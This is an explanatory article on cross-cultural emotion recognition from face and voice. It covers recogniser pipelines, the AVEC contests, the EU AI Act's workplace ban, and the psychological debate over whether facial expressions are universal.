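# Cross-cultural emotion recognition from speech and video

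## What the task is and why transfer across cultures is unsolved

Emotion recognition from speech and video uses software to estimate a person's emotional state from a recording of their face and voice. It is part of affective computing, the field that builds systems to recognise, express or respond to human emotion. Developers train such a system, called a recogniser, on recordings that people have rated for emotion, and it then estimates how people would rate new recordings. In cross-cultural emotion recognition, the training recordings come from one culture, the source culture, and the new ones from another, the target culture. Accuracy usually drops when the culture changes, and nobody has settled how much of the drop comes from culture itself.

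Cross-cultural transfer also bears on an old dispute in psychology over the universality hypothesis, the claim that people everywhere produce and recognise the same facial expressions for the same emotions. If the hypothesis holds in a strong form, a system trained on German faces should do about as well on Chinese ones. The Audio/Visual Emotion Challenge (AVEC), a series of contests with shared data and hidden test labels, ran this kind of test in 2018 and 2019. The organisers wrote in *AVEC 2019 Workshop and Challenge* (Ringeval, Cummins and colleagues, 2019) that the 2018 entries "on the whole supported" universality in the face. They also reported that every entrant's system did worse on the new culture. Whether the contests support the organisers' conclusion about universality depends on what a recogniser measures.

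### One clip through a recogniser

The SEWA database, used in the AVEC contests, consists of conversations such as a video call between two friends discussing an advert for a water tap that they have just watched. In a ten-second clip, one of them, a German woman, might laugh and say that nobody needs a tap like that. At 25 frames a second, the clip is 250 still images and a soundtrack.

Software first finds her face in each frame and marks points on it, such as the corners of the eyes and mouth. It uses these points and the look of the skin around them to estimate facial action units, which are numbered, visible facial movements. They come from the Facial Action Coding System, a catalogue that the psychologists Paul Ekman and Wallace Friesen published in 1978. Unit 1 raises the inner brows, unit 4 lowers the brows, unit 6 raises the cheeks and unit 12 pulls up the lip corners. Her laugh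 would appear mainly as units 6 and 12, whose strength rises and falls from frame to frame.

Action units describe only movement, and a movement does not reliably indicate an emotion. D'Mello and Kory (2015), in *A Review and Meta-Analysis of Multimodal Affect Detection Systems*, note that people furrow their brows when they are confused, but also when they squint at something far away. D'Mello and Kory also cite an experiment in which people rarely smiled when they acted out frustration but smiled in 90% of cases of real frustration.

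Software also measures the soundtrack, cutting it into overlapping slices of a few hundredths of a second. For each slice, it computes the pitch, the loudness and a handful of numbers, often mel-frequency cepstral coefficients, that summarise how the sound's energy is spread across low and high frequencies. These measurements describe how she speaks, and some systems add a transcript to include what she says. Many newer systems skip the hand-picked measurements and feed pixels and sound waves into a large neural network, which learns its own during training.

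The system then has to combine face and voice, a step called fusion. Feature-level fusion feeds all the measurements into a single model. Decision-level fusion uses a rule such as voting to merge the separate estimates of a face model and a voice model. Model-level fusion uses a model that learns how the two streams depend on each other. Fusion helps partly because one channel may be unavailable, since a voice model has no input while a person is silent and a face model fails when the person turns away. Across the 90 systems that D'Mello and Kory reviewed, fusion beat the best single channel by 9.83% on average. The gain was 12.7% for acted emotion but only 4.59% for natural behaviour.

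A single frame is unreliable evidence of emotion, because a mouth halfway through a laugh can look like a mouth halfway through a scream. So the model processes the measurements in order. It is often a recurrent neural network, which carries information from each moment to the next.

The output may be an emotion category from a fixed list, typically happiness, sadness, fear, anger, disgust and surprise. The woman's clip would probably be labeled "happiness". The output may instead be a set of curves that track arousal (how activated or calm a person seems) and valence (how pleasant or unpleasant their state seems) on continuous scales. Her arousal would jump at the laugh and then sink. Her valence would rise too, though perhaps less than the word "happiness" suggests, because she is making fun of the tap.

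Researchers disagree about whether to label emotions with categories or continuous scales. In *Modelling Emotions is an Elusive Pursuit in Affective Computing*, Larsen, Das and colleagues (2026) argue for scales, though they concede that categories are easier to annotate and to act on, for instance in a car that monitors its driver. In IEMOCAP, a widely used collection of acted English dialogues labelled both ways, they found that utterances with the same category label lay far apart on the continuous scales. They also ran three ready-made recognisers on the same utterances, one each for text, voice and face. All three agreed on 4.18% of the utterances, and on 54% each gave a different answer. Some of this disagreement is probably error, since the three models had different makers, but it still suggests how much a category can depend on the channel used.

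In either form, the model learns from human ratings. Several people rate each recording, and researchers combine their ratings into one label, called the gold standard. Ringeval, Michaud and colleagues (2018), in *AVEC 2018 Workshop and Challenge*, prefer that term to the more usual "ground truth" because, they reason, nobody can directly measure the emotion in a natural conversation, so researchers have only people's judgements of it. A recogniser therefore estimates how the woman seems to a handful of raters, which may differ from how she feels.

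### What "culture" means here

If the two friends are Chinese and the recogniser was trained only on Germans, errors can arise at each step. People in one place may hold back a laugh that people elsewhere would let out, because they follow different display rules, the social norms about which emotions one may show, to whom and how strongly. In Mandarin the pitch of a syllable helps to determine which word it is, so a rise that signals excitement in German may just be part of a word. Chinese raters may judge the same smile differently from German raters. The model is also fitted to how often and how broadly the people in its training set smiled, which may be wrong for the new group even if a smile means the same thing to both.

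Researchers in this field use a much simpler working definition of culture than that list. They take it to mean the country of recording or the speaker's native language, and usually both. In the 2019 contest data, for example, Ringeval and colleagues sort the speakers under the heading "Culture" into German, Hungarian and Chinese, and the raters for each group are native speakers of its language. This definition is convenient because researchers already know the country and language of every recording.

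Country and language are crude stand-ins for culture. A country's regions, generations, classes and migrant communities may differ in how openly they show feeling, and people in different countries may share a language, as Germans, Austrians and many Swiss do. The organisers also describe the German and Hungarian speakers together as representing "Western European cultures", although many people would place Hungary in central or eastern Europe, and Hungarian is unrelated to German. The samples are also small. The Chinese group in 2019 consisted of 70 people, who took part in pairs of friends or relatives and used their own webcams. Findings from this group apply to "Chinese culture" only to the extent that its members resemble everyone else in the country, and 70 people are unlikely to represent a whole country well.

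### Why researchers call the question open

In 2015, D'Mello and Kory listed generalisation across cultures among the field's persistent problems, citing a 2010 review by D'Mello and Rafael Calvo. They examined 90 systems from 84 articles published between 2004 and 2013 and reported "no notable efforts" to check whether a system held up across tasks, situations, datasets or cultures. Ringeval and colleagues relied on that review in 2018, when they introduced what they called the first cross-cultural contest in emotion recognition. They wrote that generalisation across cultures had "continually been highlighted as an open research challenge in affective computing". The 2019 version stated in similar words that the problem "has long been highlighted as an open research question".

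These sentences rest on less evidence than their repetition suggests. D'Mello and Kory coded every system on ten features, such as the number of participants and the method of fusion, but not on culture. Their remark about culture is one sentence in the discussion. It gives their impression after reading the whole literature, and it covers work only up to 2013. But their counts make the remark easy to believe. In 97% of the studies, the data came from fewer than 50 people. For 62.2% of the systems, the researchers had not kept the people in the training data separate from those in the test data. If a system hasn't been shown to work on new people from the same place, its results are very little evidence of how it would perform on people from another continent.

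By 2018, Ringeval and colleagues could cite a few direct tests of transfer across cultures. Accuracy was generally lower across cultures than within one, and it helped to train on cultures whose languages belonged to similar families. In 2026, Larsen and colleagues wrote about labels rather than transfer, but they still described the uncertainty in emotion recognisers as high. They also listed social and cultural diversity among the reasons raters disagree, so at least one of the earlier obstacles remains.

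Progress has been slow partly because most collections of recordings come from a single culture. The 2018 AVEC contest used three collections, and only one of them, SEWA, covered more than one culture. The other two contained interviews with Turkish-speaking patients and conversations in French rated by native French speakers. A team with only a single-culture collection needs a second collection to run a cross-cultural test.

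Making a second dataset also takes a lot of work, because raters have to watch the recordings and judge them moment by moment. The Chinese recordings in the 2019 contest last 3 hours and 18 minutes, and six people rated them, so a single pass without rewinding takes nearly 20 hours of work in total. The raters had to cover three scales: arousal, valence and how much the speaker liked the topic. Raters must also be native speakers, so a laboratory cannot simply reuse the ones it already has.

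The hardest obstacle is working out why a recogniser loses accuracy when it is tested on another culture. Researchers mostly test across cultures by training a recogniser on one collection of recordings and running it on another, as Ringeval and colleagues noted in 2018. The new collection brings a new language, and also different microphones, cameras and rooms, which alter the signal in ways engineers call channel effects. The task may differ too, such as a job interview instead of a chat between friends. The mix of inputs may also shift, for example if the new volunteers sit further from the camera or talk less. Statisticians call this covariate shift, meaning that the distribution of inputs changes but the link between input and label stays the same. Any of these differences can lower accuracy even if the two groups express emotion in the same way.

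SEWA removes some of the confusion, because its volunteers in every culture discussed an advert over the same video platform. But they used their own equipment, and both the language and the raters change with the culture. If a recogniser trained on Germans does badly on Hungarians, the cause could be a difference in the faces, the speech, the webcams or the raters' judgement.

### The stake at work and in education

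Such errors may affect hiring. *EU AI Act spotlight on emotional recognition systems in the workplace* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025) describes interview software that evaluates candidates' facial expressions and tone of voice for signs of enthusiasm, confidence, stress or disengagement. If the software was trained to recognize enthusiasm from people who express it openly, it may rate a candidate who grew up with more restrained display rules as disengaged, and the candidate may never find out why.

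Article 5(1)(f) of the European Union's AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, prohibits AI systems that infer people's emotions in workplaces and educational institutions, except for medical or safety purposes. Recital 44, part of the Act's statement of reasons, gives cultural variation as one ground for the ban. It cites "serious concerns about the scientific basis" of such systems, particularly as "expression of emotions vary considerably across cultures and situations", and even within one person. It also lists limited generalisability as a key shortcoming and discrimination as a possible result.

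Culture is only part of the reason for the ban, and probably not the main part. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under EU AI Act* traces the ban chiefly to the imbalance of power between employers and workers and between schools and students. The ban's scope fits that reading. Under the Commission's guidelines, it covers hiring and admissions but allows a shop to use emotion recognition on its customers, even though their expressions vary across cultures as much as those of its staff.

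The Act's definition of emotion recognition excludes software that only detects a smile, a frown or a raised voice, unless someone uses the detection to infer an emotion. A program that reports action unit 12 therefore meets the definition only if it goes on to infer an emotion such as "happy". The Act does not count pain or fatigue as emotions, so it allows systems that monitor drivers for drowsiness. The ban also excludes inference from written text because it covers only biometric data such as the face and voice.

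The ban has applied since 2 February 2025 and was still in force in December 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act from 27 July 2026. It prohibited AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent, but left the emotion provision unchanged. The maximum fine for a breach is €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, the opening post of the same series.

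Outside work and education, emotion recognition remains legal in the EU but counts as high-risk. Deployers must inform the people subjected to it, as the commentary *Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. and Council of June 13, 2024* explains. That duty has applied since 2 August 2026, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI* by the law firm COBALT. The Omnibus postponed the heavier obligations for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027. These include Article 10's requirement that training and test data take account of the geographical setting in which the system will operate. Once they apply, a company that wants to sell a recogniser trained on Germans to a call centre in Budapest will be legally required to address the transfer problem.

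## The claim that facial expressions are universal, and what people's judgements show

The difficulty of adapting an emotion recogniser trained on Germans to Hungarians depends partly on how much facial expressions differ between cultures, which scholars have debated since Charles Darwin. In 1872, after sending a questionnaire to colleagues abroad, Darwin argued that people in different cultures show the same state of mind with the same facial movements, as the review *Representations of facial expressions since Darwin* recounts. A large majority of emotion researchers endorsed universality in a 2014 survey, according to *Reading Emotions From Faces in Two Indigenous Societies*, by Crivelli, Jarillo and colleagues. But "universality" can mean at least three things, and evidence for one may be poor evidence for another.

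### Three claims under one name

The claim about production is that people who feel the same emotion make the same facial movements wherever they live. An angry person would scowl in Berlin and in a Namibian village, unless something prevented it. To test this, researchers have to find out what people feel without relying on their faces, usually by asking them. Evidence that angry people seldom scowl, or that people scowl just as often when they aren't angry, such as while doing a crossword, would count against the claim.

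The claim about category recognition is that people everywhere see the same emotion in the same face, so a scowl looks angry to everyone. Researchers need only photographs and willing judges to test it, which is probably why so many studies have done so. The clearest evidence against it would be a society where most people see an emotion other than the predicted one in a face. Low agreement would also count against it, but the claim doesn't specify how low. The psychologists Jonathan Haidt and Dacher Keltner suggested in 1999 that 70% to 90% of people should choose the predicted emotion, as Crivelli and colleagues note. Gendron, Roberson and colleagues (2014), in *Perceptions of Emotion From Facial Expressions Are Not Culturally Universal*, set a higher standard for a strict version of the claim, which is that judgements should barely vary between cultures.

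The weakest claim is minimal universality, a term from the psychologist James Russell. It holds that observers everywhere can judge valence and arousal from a face, at least roughly, while culture, language and the situation supply the rest. A society that took smiles for displeasure would refute this claim. If people everywhere could tell anger from fear by the face alone, that would refute the idea that they agree only on valence and arousal, since both emotions are unpleasant and high in arousal.

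In *Facial expressions of emotion* (1995), Russell wrote that his exchange with Ekman and another psychologist, Carroll Izard, had produced agreement on at least minimal universality, so the dispute has mostly concerned the two stronger claims. But even the weak claim may overstate the face's role. In *Moving on from the Basic Emotion Theory of Facial Expressions* (2015), Russell concedes that he had expected people to rely more on the face than on the situation when judging valence, and that experiments had shown the opposite.

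Agreement among observers also does not settle the claim about production. Russell points out that people hear melancholy in the baying of wolves and joy in birdsong. Listeners could all agree that wolves sound melancholy and still be wrong about what wolves feel.

### The studies that made the case

Ekman and Izard began similar research at about the same time, both with advice from the psychologist Silvan Tomkins, who told neither about the other. Ekman (1993) recalls that this was an unwelcome surprise but helped the science by producing independent replications. Each found that people in a range of literate Western and Eastern cultures largely agreed on which emotion word matched each face.

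In 1969 Ekman, Richard Sorenson and Friesen published a comparison that included two small-scale societies, the Fore of New Guinea and the Sadong of Borneo. Participants matched photographs of faces to emotion words, which some of the Fore heard in Pidgin and others in their own language. The percentages below come from Penn State's *Basic Emotion Theory and Social Constructivist Theory*, a course text that reproduces the original results. A plain number is the share of participants who chose the predicted word. Where another word was the most popular answer, the table gives that word and its share.

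| Face shown | United States | Brazil | Japan | Fore (Pidgin) | Fore (own language) | Sadong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Happiness | 97 | 97 | 87 | 99 | 82 | 92 |
| Fear | 88 | 77 | 71 | 46 | 54 | 40 |
| Disgust or contempt | 82 | 86 | 82 | 29 | 44 | sadness 26 |
| Anger | 69 | 82 | 63 | 56 | 50 | 64 |
| Surprise | 91 | 82 | 87 | 38 | fear 45 | 36 |
| Sadness | 73 | 82 | 74 | 55 | anger 56 | 52 |

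In the three large countries, the predicted word was always the most common choice by a wide margin. Among the Fore and the Sadong, it was the most common choice in 15 of 18 cases, but apart from happiness its share was never above 64%. Someone guessing among six words would be right about 17% of the time. The Sadong score of 40% for fear is therefore far better than guessing, but it also means that most Sadong participants gave a different answer. Much of the later argument is about which of these facts matters.

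Ekman and Friesen returned to the Fore for a study published in 1971. Ekman stresses that its participants could not have learned the expressions from films or magazines. This time the researchers told each participant a short story and asked which photograph showed the person in it, giving adults three photographs to choose from and children two. Participants didn't have to match a face to a single word, which was useful because Ekman had found no Fore term for disgust.

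The adults did well on most stories. Between 86% and 100% picked the smiling face for the story about a man whose friends had come, depending on the other two photographs shown. The range was 82% to 87% for anger and 69% to 87% for sadness. The two disgust stories scored 77% and 89%, and surprise scored 65% and 71%. In the fear story, someone was alone and unarmed in a house while a wild pig stood in the doorway. When the alternatives did not include a surprised face, 64% to 87% of adults chose the fearful one. When a surprised face was included, only 28% to 52% did, and the low end of that range is slightly below the 33% expected from random choice.

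The children scored from 76% to 100%, and Penn State takes their success as further support for an evolved ability, which seems generous. A child guessing between two photographs would be right half the time, compared with a third of the time for a guessing adult. The children also never had to tell fear from surprise in the pig story, which the adults had failed to do. And several of the stories named the emotion: the man whose friends had come "is happy", and the one whose child had died "feels very sad". Participants still had to match the Fore word to a stranger's face, but for those emotions the story did little to remove the problem of translation.

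In 1987 Ekman and colleagues extended the work to ten cultures, including Estonia and the Minangkabau of Sumatra. Participants saw three photographs for each of six emotions, all of white men and women, and chose one of seven emotion words for each photograph. In every culture, most participants chose the predicted word. The share ranged from 60% for disgust in Japan to 98% for happiness in Scotland. Participants then rated how strongly each photograph showed each of the seven emotions. This second task let them report several emotions in one face, and in every culture they still gave the predicted emotion the highest rating.

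### How a list of answers can raise agreement

In 1994 Russell published a long critique of these methods, and he restates his objections in the 2015 essay. He objected that the faces were posed and exaggerated, and that they were shown without voice, movement or context. He also objected that each participant judged a whole series of faces and had to choose from a fixed list of emotions (the forced-choice objection). Russell does not consider any single feature fatal, but he worries that they all push scores in the predicted direction.

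A made-up case shows how the list does this. Suppose 100 people look at a photograph of a gasping, wide-eyed face and have to choose from happy, surprised, afraid, angry, disgusted and sad. Only 20 of them see fear in the face. The other 80 see only that the person feels bad and is agitated. Crivelli and colleagues observe that knowing only valence and arousal cuts the six options to three: afraid, angry and disgusted. If the 80 divide evenly among the three, about 27 of them choose "afraid". With the 20 who saw fear, that makes 47%, nearly three times the 17% expected from blind guessing. A researcher would correctly report that people chose "afraid" far more often than chance.

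If a share *r* of people recognise the emotion and the rest guess among the *k* options they haven't ruled out, the expected score is *r* + (1 − *r*)/*k*. Even if *r* stays at 20%, the score rises from 33% when people guess among all six words to 47% when they guess among three. If the participants have already used "angry" for a scowl and "disgusted" for a wrinkled nose, and they dislike using a word twice, only "afraid" is left, so *k* is 1 and the score is 100%. Had the researcher asked an open question, the same 20% would have said "afraid" and the rest might have said "upset" or "shouting".

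The smile is the extreme case, because "happy" is the only clearly pleasant word on the list and anyone who can tell pleasant from unpleasant will choose it. The high happiness scores found in nearly every study are therefore the least informative. The Fore who heard the words in Pidgin chose "fear" for the fearful face 46% of the time and "anger" 31% of the time. These scores are close to those in the made-up case, but they would also occur if 46% of them really did recognise fear, so the scores alone can't show which explanation is right.

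People use elimination to match faces to emotion labels when the task allows it. In experiments by Russell, Nicole Nelson and Marissa DiGirolamo, children and adults first matched several standard faces to standard labels. They then saw an unfamiliar face and a list of labels that included the made-up word "pax", and they chose "pax" as the emotion the face expressed. They could not have recognised pax, so people can score highly on a matching task without recognising the emotion.

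Ekman replied in 1994 that other methods had given comparable results. In Matsumoto and Ekman's (2004) summary of his reply, people also agree about faces when they match them to short stories or describe them in their own words. Matching faces to stories only partly answers the objection, since people can eliminate stories or photographs as easily as words. Free description answers it much better, because there is no list to work through. Izard had tried free description by 1971, and Ekman reports that people across cultures still agreed on most emotions. Izard also joined the exchange in 1994, arguing that people can recognise emotions in faces without language. On that view, a list of words could only help people report what they had already seen.

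One problem with the free descriptions is that Izard's participants belonged to literate cultures, where people may have learned the conventional expressions from one another or from films. Sorenson, Ekman's co-author on the 1969 paper, reported in 1975 on people in isolated groups who had named posed faces in their own words. According to Gendron and colleagues, those results gave no evidence of universal recognition, and robust evidence from remote societies came only from experiments that supplied a word or a story. Sorenson also wrote that the local translators talked with participants during the expeditions and may have steered them towards the answers they thought the visitors wanted.

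Some of the 1971 results are nonetheless hard to explain by lists and good guessing. In one version of the pig story, participants chose between a fearful face, an angry one and a disgusted one. All three are unpleasant and activated, so someone who saw only valence and arousal would be right a third of the time, yet 64% of 92 adults chose the fearful face. In one version of the anger story, the choices were anger, fear and sadness. Someone who saw only valence and arousal could rule out sadness and would then be right half the time, but 87% of 31 adults chose the angry face. Unless the translators gave the answers away, these Fore participants were telling unpleasant emotions apart.

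### Going back to remote societies

For about forty years hardly anyone repeated the experiments in isolated groups. Gendron and colleagues did so with the Himba, herders of cattle and goats in north-western Namibia. They asked 54 Himba and 67 visitors to a Boston museum to sort 36 photographs into piles, so that everyone in a pile was feeling the same thing. The photographs showed six African American men and women, each posing anger, fear, sadness, disgust, happiness and a neutral face. The researchers chose people whose facial structure raters had judged closest to that of the Himba. To vary what Russell had objected to, they had half the participants in each group sort freely, while the other half heard a list of the six emotions beforehand and reminders as they worked.

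If people everywhere see the six categories, free sorting should yield roughly six piles that match them. The Americans came fairly close. In a cluster analysis, which groups the photographs people most often put together, smiling, scowling, wide-eyed and neutral faces formed separate clusters, but sad and disgusted faces were mixed. The Himba made piles of smiling faces and of wide-eyed faces, but scowls, pouts and wrinkled noses did not form piles of their own. When the researchers asked what was in each pile, Americans mostly offered emotion words, while the Himba tended to name actions such as laughing or looking at something. After hearing the list, Americans also separated sadness from disgust. The Himba sorts changed less and still didn't reproduce the six categories.

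Himba participants sorted smiling faces into one pile and wide-eyed, fearful faces into another without emotion words to guide them, which defenders of universality can cite as support. Gendron and colleagues suggest that the participants might have been responding to valence and arousal, because the smiles were the only pleasant faces in the set and the fearful faces showed the most arousal, but they acknowledge that this is speculation. Testing it would require other pleasant faces and some surprised ones, which the set lacked.

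Sorting is also harder than matching. Even the Americans, whose emotion categories are not in dispute, failed to produce all six piles when they sorted freely, so the Himba's failure is weaker evidence against universality than it looks. One of the study's measures also gives only modest support to the idea that words create the pattern, and firmer support for a difference between the cultures. The researchers scored how consistently people kept faces of one type together, and the Americans averaged 67% and the Himba 50%. Across both groups, hearing the words raised the score only from 54% to 59%, a difference just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance.

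The Himba may not be the only people who describe faces by naming actions. *Emotion Perception in Hadza Hunter-Gatherers* reports that some Hadza participants also described wide-eyed faces as looking at something, both for the face supposed to show fear and for the one supposed to show surprise.

Stronger counter-evidence came from the Trobriand Islands, off Papua New Guinea. Crivelli, Russell and colleagues (2016), in *The fear gasping face as a threat display in a Melanesian society*, showed adolescents six faces and asked them to point to the person who felt a given emotion. They could also answer that the right face was missing or that they didn't know. All 36 participants in this part of the study pointed to the smile for happiness. The predicted face was chosen by 53% for sadness, 39% for fear, 22% for disgust and 6% for anger. When asked who was angry, 56% pointed to the gasping face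 that Western participants call afraid. In another group, 69% chose that face when asked who was making a threat.

The researchers had not expected this, so they checked it with new participants and a different method. They asked 58 Trobrianders and 58 Spaniards of similar age which of four faces belonged to someone about to attack. Among the Trobrianders, 78% chose the gasping face and 16% chose the scowl. The Spaniards most often chose the scowl (47%). Crivelli and colleagues connect the result with similar threat faces observed elsewhere, including the wide-eyed expressions in the Maori haka.

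A confusing task can produce low scores, but confused people don't converge on the same unpredicted answer in two different tasks. This result is among the clearest evidence in the literature against universal category recognition, at least for fear and anger. It doesn't count against minimal universality because, as the researchers note, a gasp and a scowl are both unpleasant and activated. They also acknowledge that they used a small set of still photographs of white Westerners and that adults might have answered differently. The result also fits poorly with the 1971 study, in which the Fore, who also live in Papua New Guinea, mostly told fearful faces from angry ones. The two peoples may read faces differently, but the studies also used different photographs and stories, and Ekman's team worked through translators, while Carlos Crivelli and the anthropologist Sergio Jarillo had learned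 the Trobrianders' language.

The same team's other 2016 study, *Reading Emotions From Faces in Two Indigenous Societies*, covered 68 Trobriand children and adolescents, 36 on Matemo Island in Mozambique and 113 children in Madrid. The Spanish children matched faces to emotions as predicted on 83% to 100% of trials. In the Trobriand Islands the figure was 58% for happiness and between 7% and 46% for the other emotions. On Matemo it was 56% for happiness and 22% to 53% for the rest. The 58% for happiness contrasts with the team's other Trobriand study, in which every participant connected the smile with happiness on much the same task. Because a change of photographs or villages can shift a score that much, no single percentage from a small sample deserves much weight.

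Crivelli and colleagues also cite a 2008 study in Burkina Faso by Jessica Tracy and Richard Robins, who counted 12.5% as chance. Participants chose the predicted emotion 47.5% of the time overall, 84% of the time for happiness, 33% for anger and 30% for fear. Happiness meets Haidt and Keltner's standard of at least 70% in most remote societies, and no other emotion meets it consistently.

### In-group advantage and the idea of dialects

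Remote societies provide the strongest test of universality, but an emotion recogniser is more likely to be used across countries whose people watch some of the same films. Most of the judgement studies compared groups from countries like these. Elfenbein and Ambady pooled the judgement studies in a 2002 meta-analysis, *On the universality and cultural specificity of emotion recognition*. People recognised emotions across cultures at better than chance levels, but they were more accurate when the person expressing the emotion belonged to their own national, ethnic or regional group. This in-group advantage was smaller between groups that had more contact with each other, measured by such things as living in the same nation, physical closeness and telephone traffic. Members of minority groups were better at judging the majority than majority members were at judging them.

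The forced-choice problem also applies to the above-chance result. Gendron and colleagues remark that nearly all the pooled studies gave people a list to choose from, so the meta-analysis could not compare studies with and without one. The objection is weaker against the in-group advantage, because a list should raise everybody's score, whoever is in the photograph, and can't easily explain why people do better with their own group.

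Suppose Americans score 85% and Japanese people score 70% on the same photographs of Americans. The gap might be an in-group advantage, but the Americans might also be more used to such tests, or the Japanese word for one of the emotions might be a poor translation. A balanced design rules out these other explanations by having both groups judge photographs of both Americans and Japanese people. If each group does better on photographs of its own members, general skill can't be the reason. Many studies did not use this design, and Elfenbein and Ambady found lower cross-cultural accuracy in those that did.

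Hillary Elfenbein and Nalini Ambady then developed dialect theory. They proposed that people everywhere share a basic language of expression, which each culture speaks with its own accent. A person can therefore read a foreign smile or scowl but miss some of the detail they would catch in one from their own culture. In *Cultural Similarity's Consequences*, Elfenbein and Ambady (2003) argued that researchers should explain the gap in accuracy between judging one's own group and judging another, and that this gap should depend on how different the two cultures are. They reanalysed four large studies to test this.

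Dialect theory fits the meta-analysis well, partly because it predicts so little. It predicts only that agreement will be above chance and that cultures will differ, and nearly every study has found both. Minimal universality also predicts above-chance agreement. Studying the facial movements themselves would provide a sharper test. If Germans and Chinese people make slightly different angry faces, and the in-group advantage shrinks when actors from both groups make exactly the same movements, then the advantage comes from differences in expression. If the advantage persists with identical movements, it comes from the observer, who may attend more closely to people like themselves.

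Rachael Jack and colleagues looked for the accent by studying which facial movements people picture when they think of an emotion. The University of Glasgow's *Darwin was wrong* (2012) describes the method. The team recorded people who could move each muscle in the Facial Action Coding System separately, and used the recordings to build a computer-generated face that could make any combination of movements. Fifteen Western and fifteen East Asian participants saw 4,800 short animations of random movements. When an animation looked to them like one of the six basic emotions, they said which one and how intense it was. The researchers then worked back from the answers to the movements, a technique called reverse correlation. This let them reconstruct each person's mental picture of anger, fear and so on without deciding beforehand what an angry face looks like.

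The Western participants largely shared a distinct set of facial movements for each of the six emotions. The East Asian participants did not, and their mental pictures of different emotions overlapped. *Representations of facial expressions since Darwin* adds that the mouth and lower face carried more of the information for Western participants, and the eyes and upper face more for the Chinese participants. East Asian participants also relied on early movement around the eyes to judge an emotion's intensity.

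Jack concluded that the results refute the idea of six universal expressions. A commentary in Discover accepted that the data show some surprising cultural differences but called the rhetoric overblown, which seems about right. The experiment tested what thirty people expect to see, not what they do with their own faces or how well they would read someone else's. It also gave the Chinese participants six categories taken from Western research. If they wouldn't naturally divide emotions that way, we would expect overlap, and it would reflect the labels as much as the faces. A later study by Jack's group partly addressed this objection by modelling over 60 emotions in Western European and East Asian participants. Its results also went against the idea of six universal expressions, according to *Data-driven psychophysical methods to diversify SIAs and address bias*, a review about making virtual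 characters and robots suit more cultures.

According to the same review, people in Western societies associate a broad smile with intelligence and competence, while people in some Eastern societies associate it with naivety or incompetence. Matching tasks would miss this difference, because two observers could both label a face "happy" and still form opposite opinions of the person.

### Display rules and what faces do when people feel something

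Ekman's claim of universality allows for people in different cultures to look different in the same situation. The Paul Ekman Group's *Universal Facial Expressions* describes expressions as "both universal and culture-specific", and Ekman reconciles the two with display rules, which are norms learned in childhood. An emotion triggers the universal expression, and the person then suppresses, weakens, exaggerates or masks it according to these rules. A woman who finds a joke funny at a funeral may press her lips together, but on Ekman's account her amusement started the same smile it would have started anywhere.

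Display rules and dialects are both compromises that allow for cultural differences. A display rule changes whether and how strongly people show an expression, while a dialect changes its form.

Russell objects that display rules make the theory immune to evidence, because if happy people don't smile, its defenders can always say a display rule stopped them. The objection is fair against researchers who bring in a rule after seeing the result, but not against those who state the rule first. For example, a researcher could predict that people from a particular country will show less disgust than others at a film when a superior is in the room, but just as much when they are alone. If they showed less in both conditions, that display rule would be wrong.

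Studies of people's faces during real emotion have given little support to the claim about production. Russell cites Augusta Gaspar and Francisco Esteves, who recorded three-year-olds during emotional episodes. The prototypical joyful face appeared in at most 27% of the matching episodes, the fearful one in 11%, the surprised one in 5% and the angry one never. Three-year-olds have had little time to learn display rules, so those rules are unlikely to explain the results. In a 1994 experiment by Erika Rosenberg and Ekman, people watching a disgusting film showed a specific emotional expression with a probability of 0.50 when they reported feeling that emotion, against 0.30 at other moments. A second film clip did not give the same result. Robert Kraut and Robert Johnston observed people bowling and found that happy bowlers rarely smiled unless they were interacting with someone. People are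 often happy in company, so smiles can accompany happiness even if company is the main cause of the smiling.

*Emotional Expressions Reconsidered* (Barrett et al., 2019) reviewed this literature and concluded that people smile when happy and scowl when angry more often than chance would predict, but that how they express an emotion varies substantially across cultures and situations, and even between people in the same situation. Lisa Feldman Barrett was also an author of the Himba study, so the review comes from one side of the dispute, though its conclusion matches the figures that Russell cites.

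Supporters of universality can answer that critics have mostly tested six emotions against six exaggerated poses, and that real faces are subtler. *How emotion is experienced and expressed in multiple cultures*, a 2024 experiment, instead collected 45,231 facial reactions to 2,185 videos, largely in North America, Europe and Japan. Participants reported what they felt, and both people and software coded how their faces moved. The reports varied along 21 dimensions of emotion, and facial movement predicted at least 12 of them, despite what the researchers call massive individual differences. The movements that accompanied each feeling were considerably similar across the cultures. In Japan, many of them accompanied similar feelings but differed in intensity, as display rules would produce.

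The experiment gives better evidence than the posed photographs that people in different cultures produce similar expressions, because the researchers asked people what they felt and did not tell them what face to make. It also weakens the idea that cultural differences in faces must be differences in what the faces mean. But the participants came mostly from wealthy countries whose people often see one another on screens, so the experiment can't distinguish inherited expressions from widely copied ones.

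## Facial movement measured by machine across countries

The judgement studies used small sets of photographs, most of them posed. To find out which expressions people make in ordinary life, and whether these differ between countries, researchers need far more footage than people could code by hand. Several teams have therefore used software to measure faces in thousands or even millions of images and videos.

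Some of this software reports only which action units are active in each face. Other software scores expressions such as "awe" or "anger". Like a recogniser, it learns from faces that people have labelled with these words, so its score for "awe" depends on how those people used the word. Action units don't depend on emotion words in this way, but software that detects them can still make errors on faces unlike those in its training data.

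### Forty-three combinations of movements

In *Cross-Cultural and Cultural-Specific Production and Perception of Facial Expressions of Emotion*, Srinivasan and Martinez (2018) looked for the combinations of action units that people use in different parts of the world. They took 821 English words for feelings from WordNet, a database that links words by meaning. Professional translators put the words into Spanish, Mandarin, Farsi and Russian, and the researchers entered them into search engines in 31 countries, collecting about 7.2 million images of faces.

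Software then marked 14 action units as present or absent in each image, which allows 2^14, or 16,384, combinations. Srinivasan and Martinez counted a combination as cross-cultural if it appeared in at least 100 images in each of the five language groups, and as culture-specific if it reached 100 in some groups but not all. They found 35 cross-cultural combinations and 8 culture-specific ones. For each combination, they checked at least ten images per language group by hand.

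Pictures found by searching for "joy" are often posed, so the researchers also ran the software on 10,000 hours of YouTube documentaries, interviews and debates. All 43 combinations appeared there too, so they are unlikely to exist only in stock photographs. The researchers did not report how often each one appeared in each country's videos.

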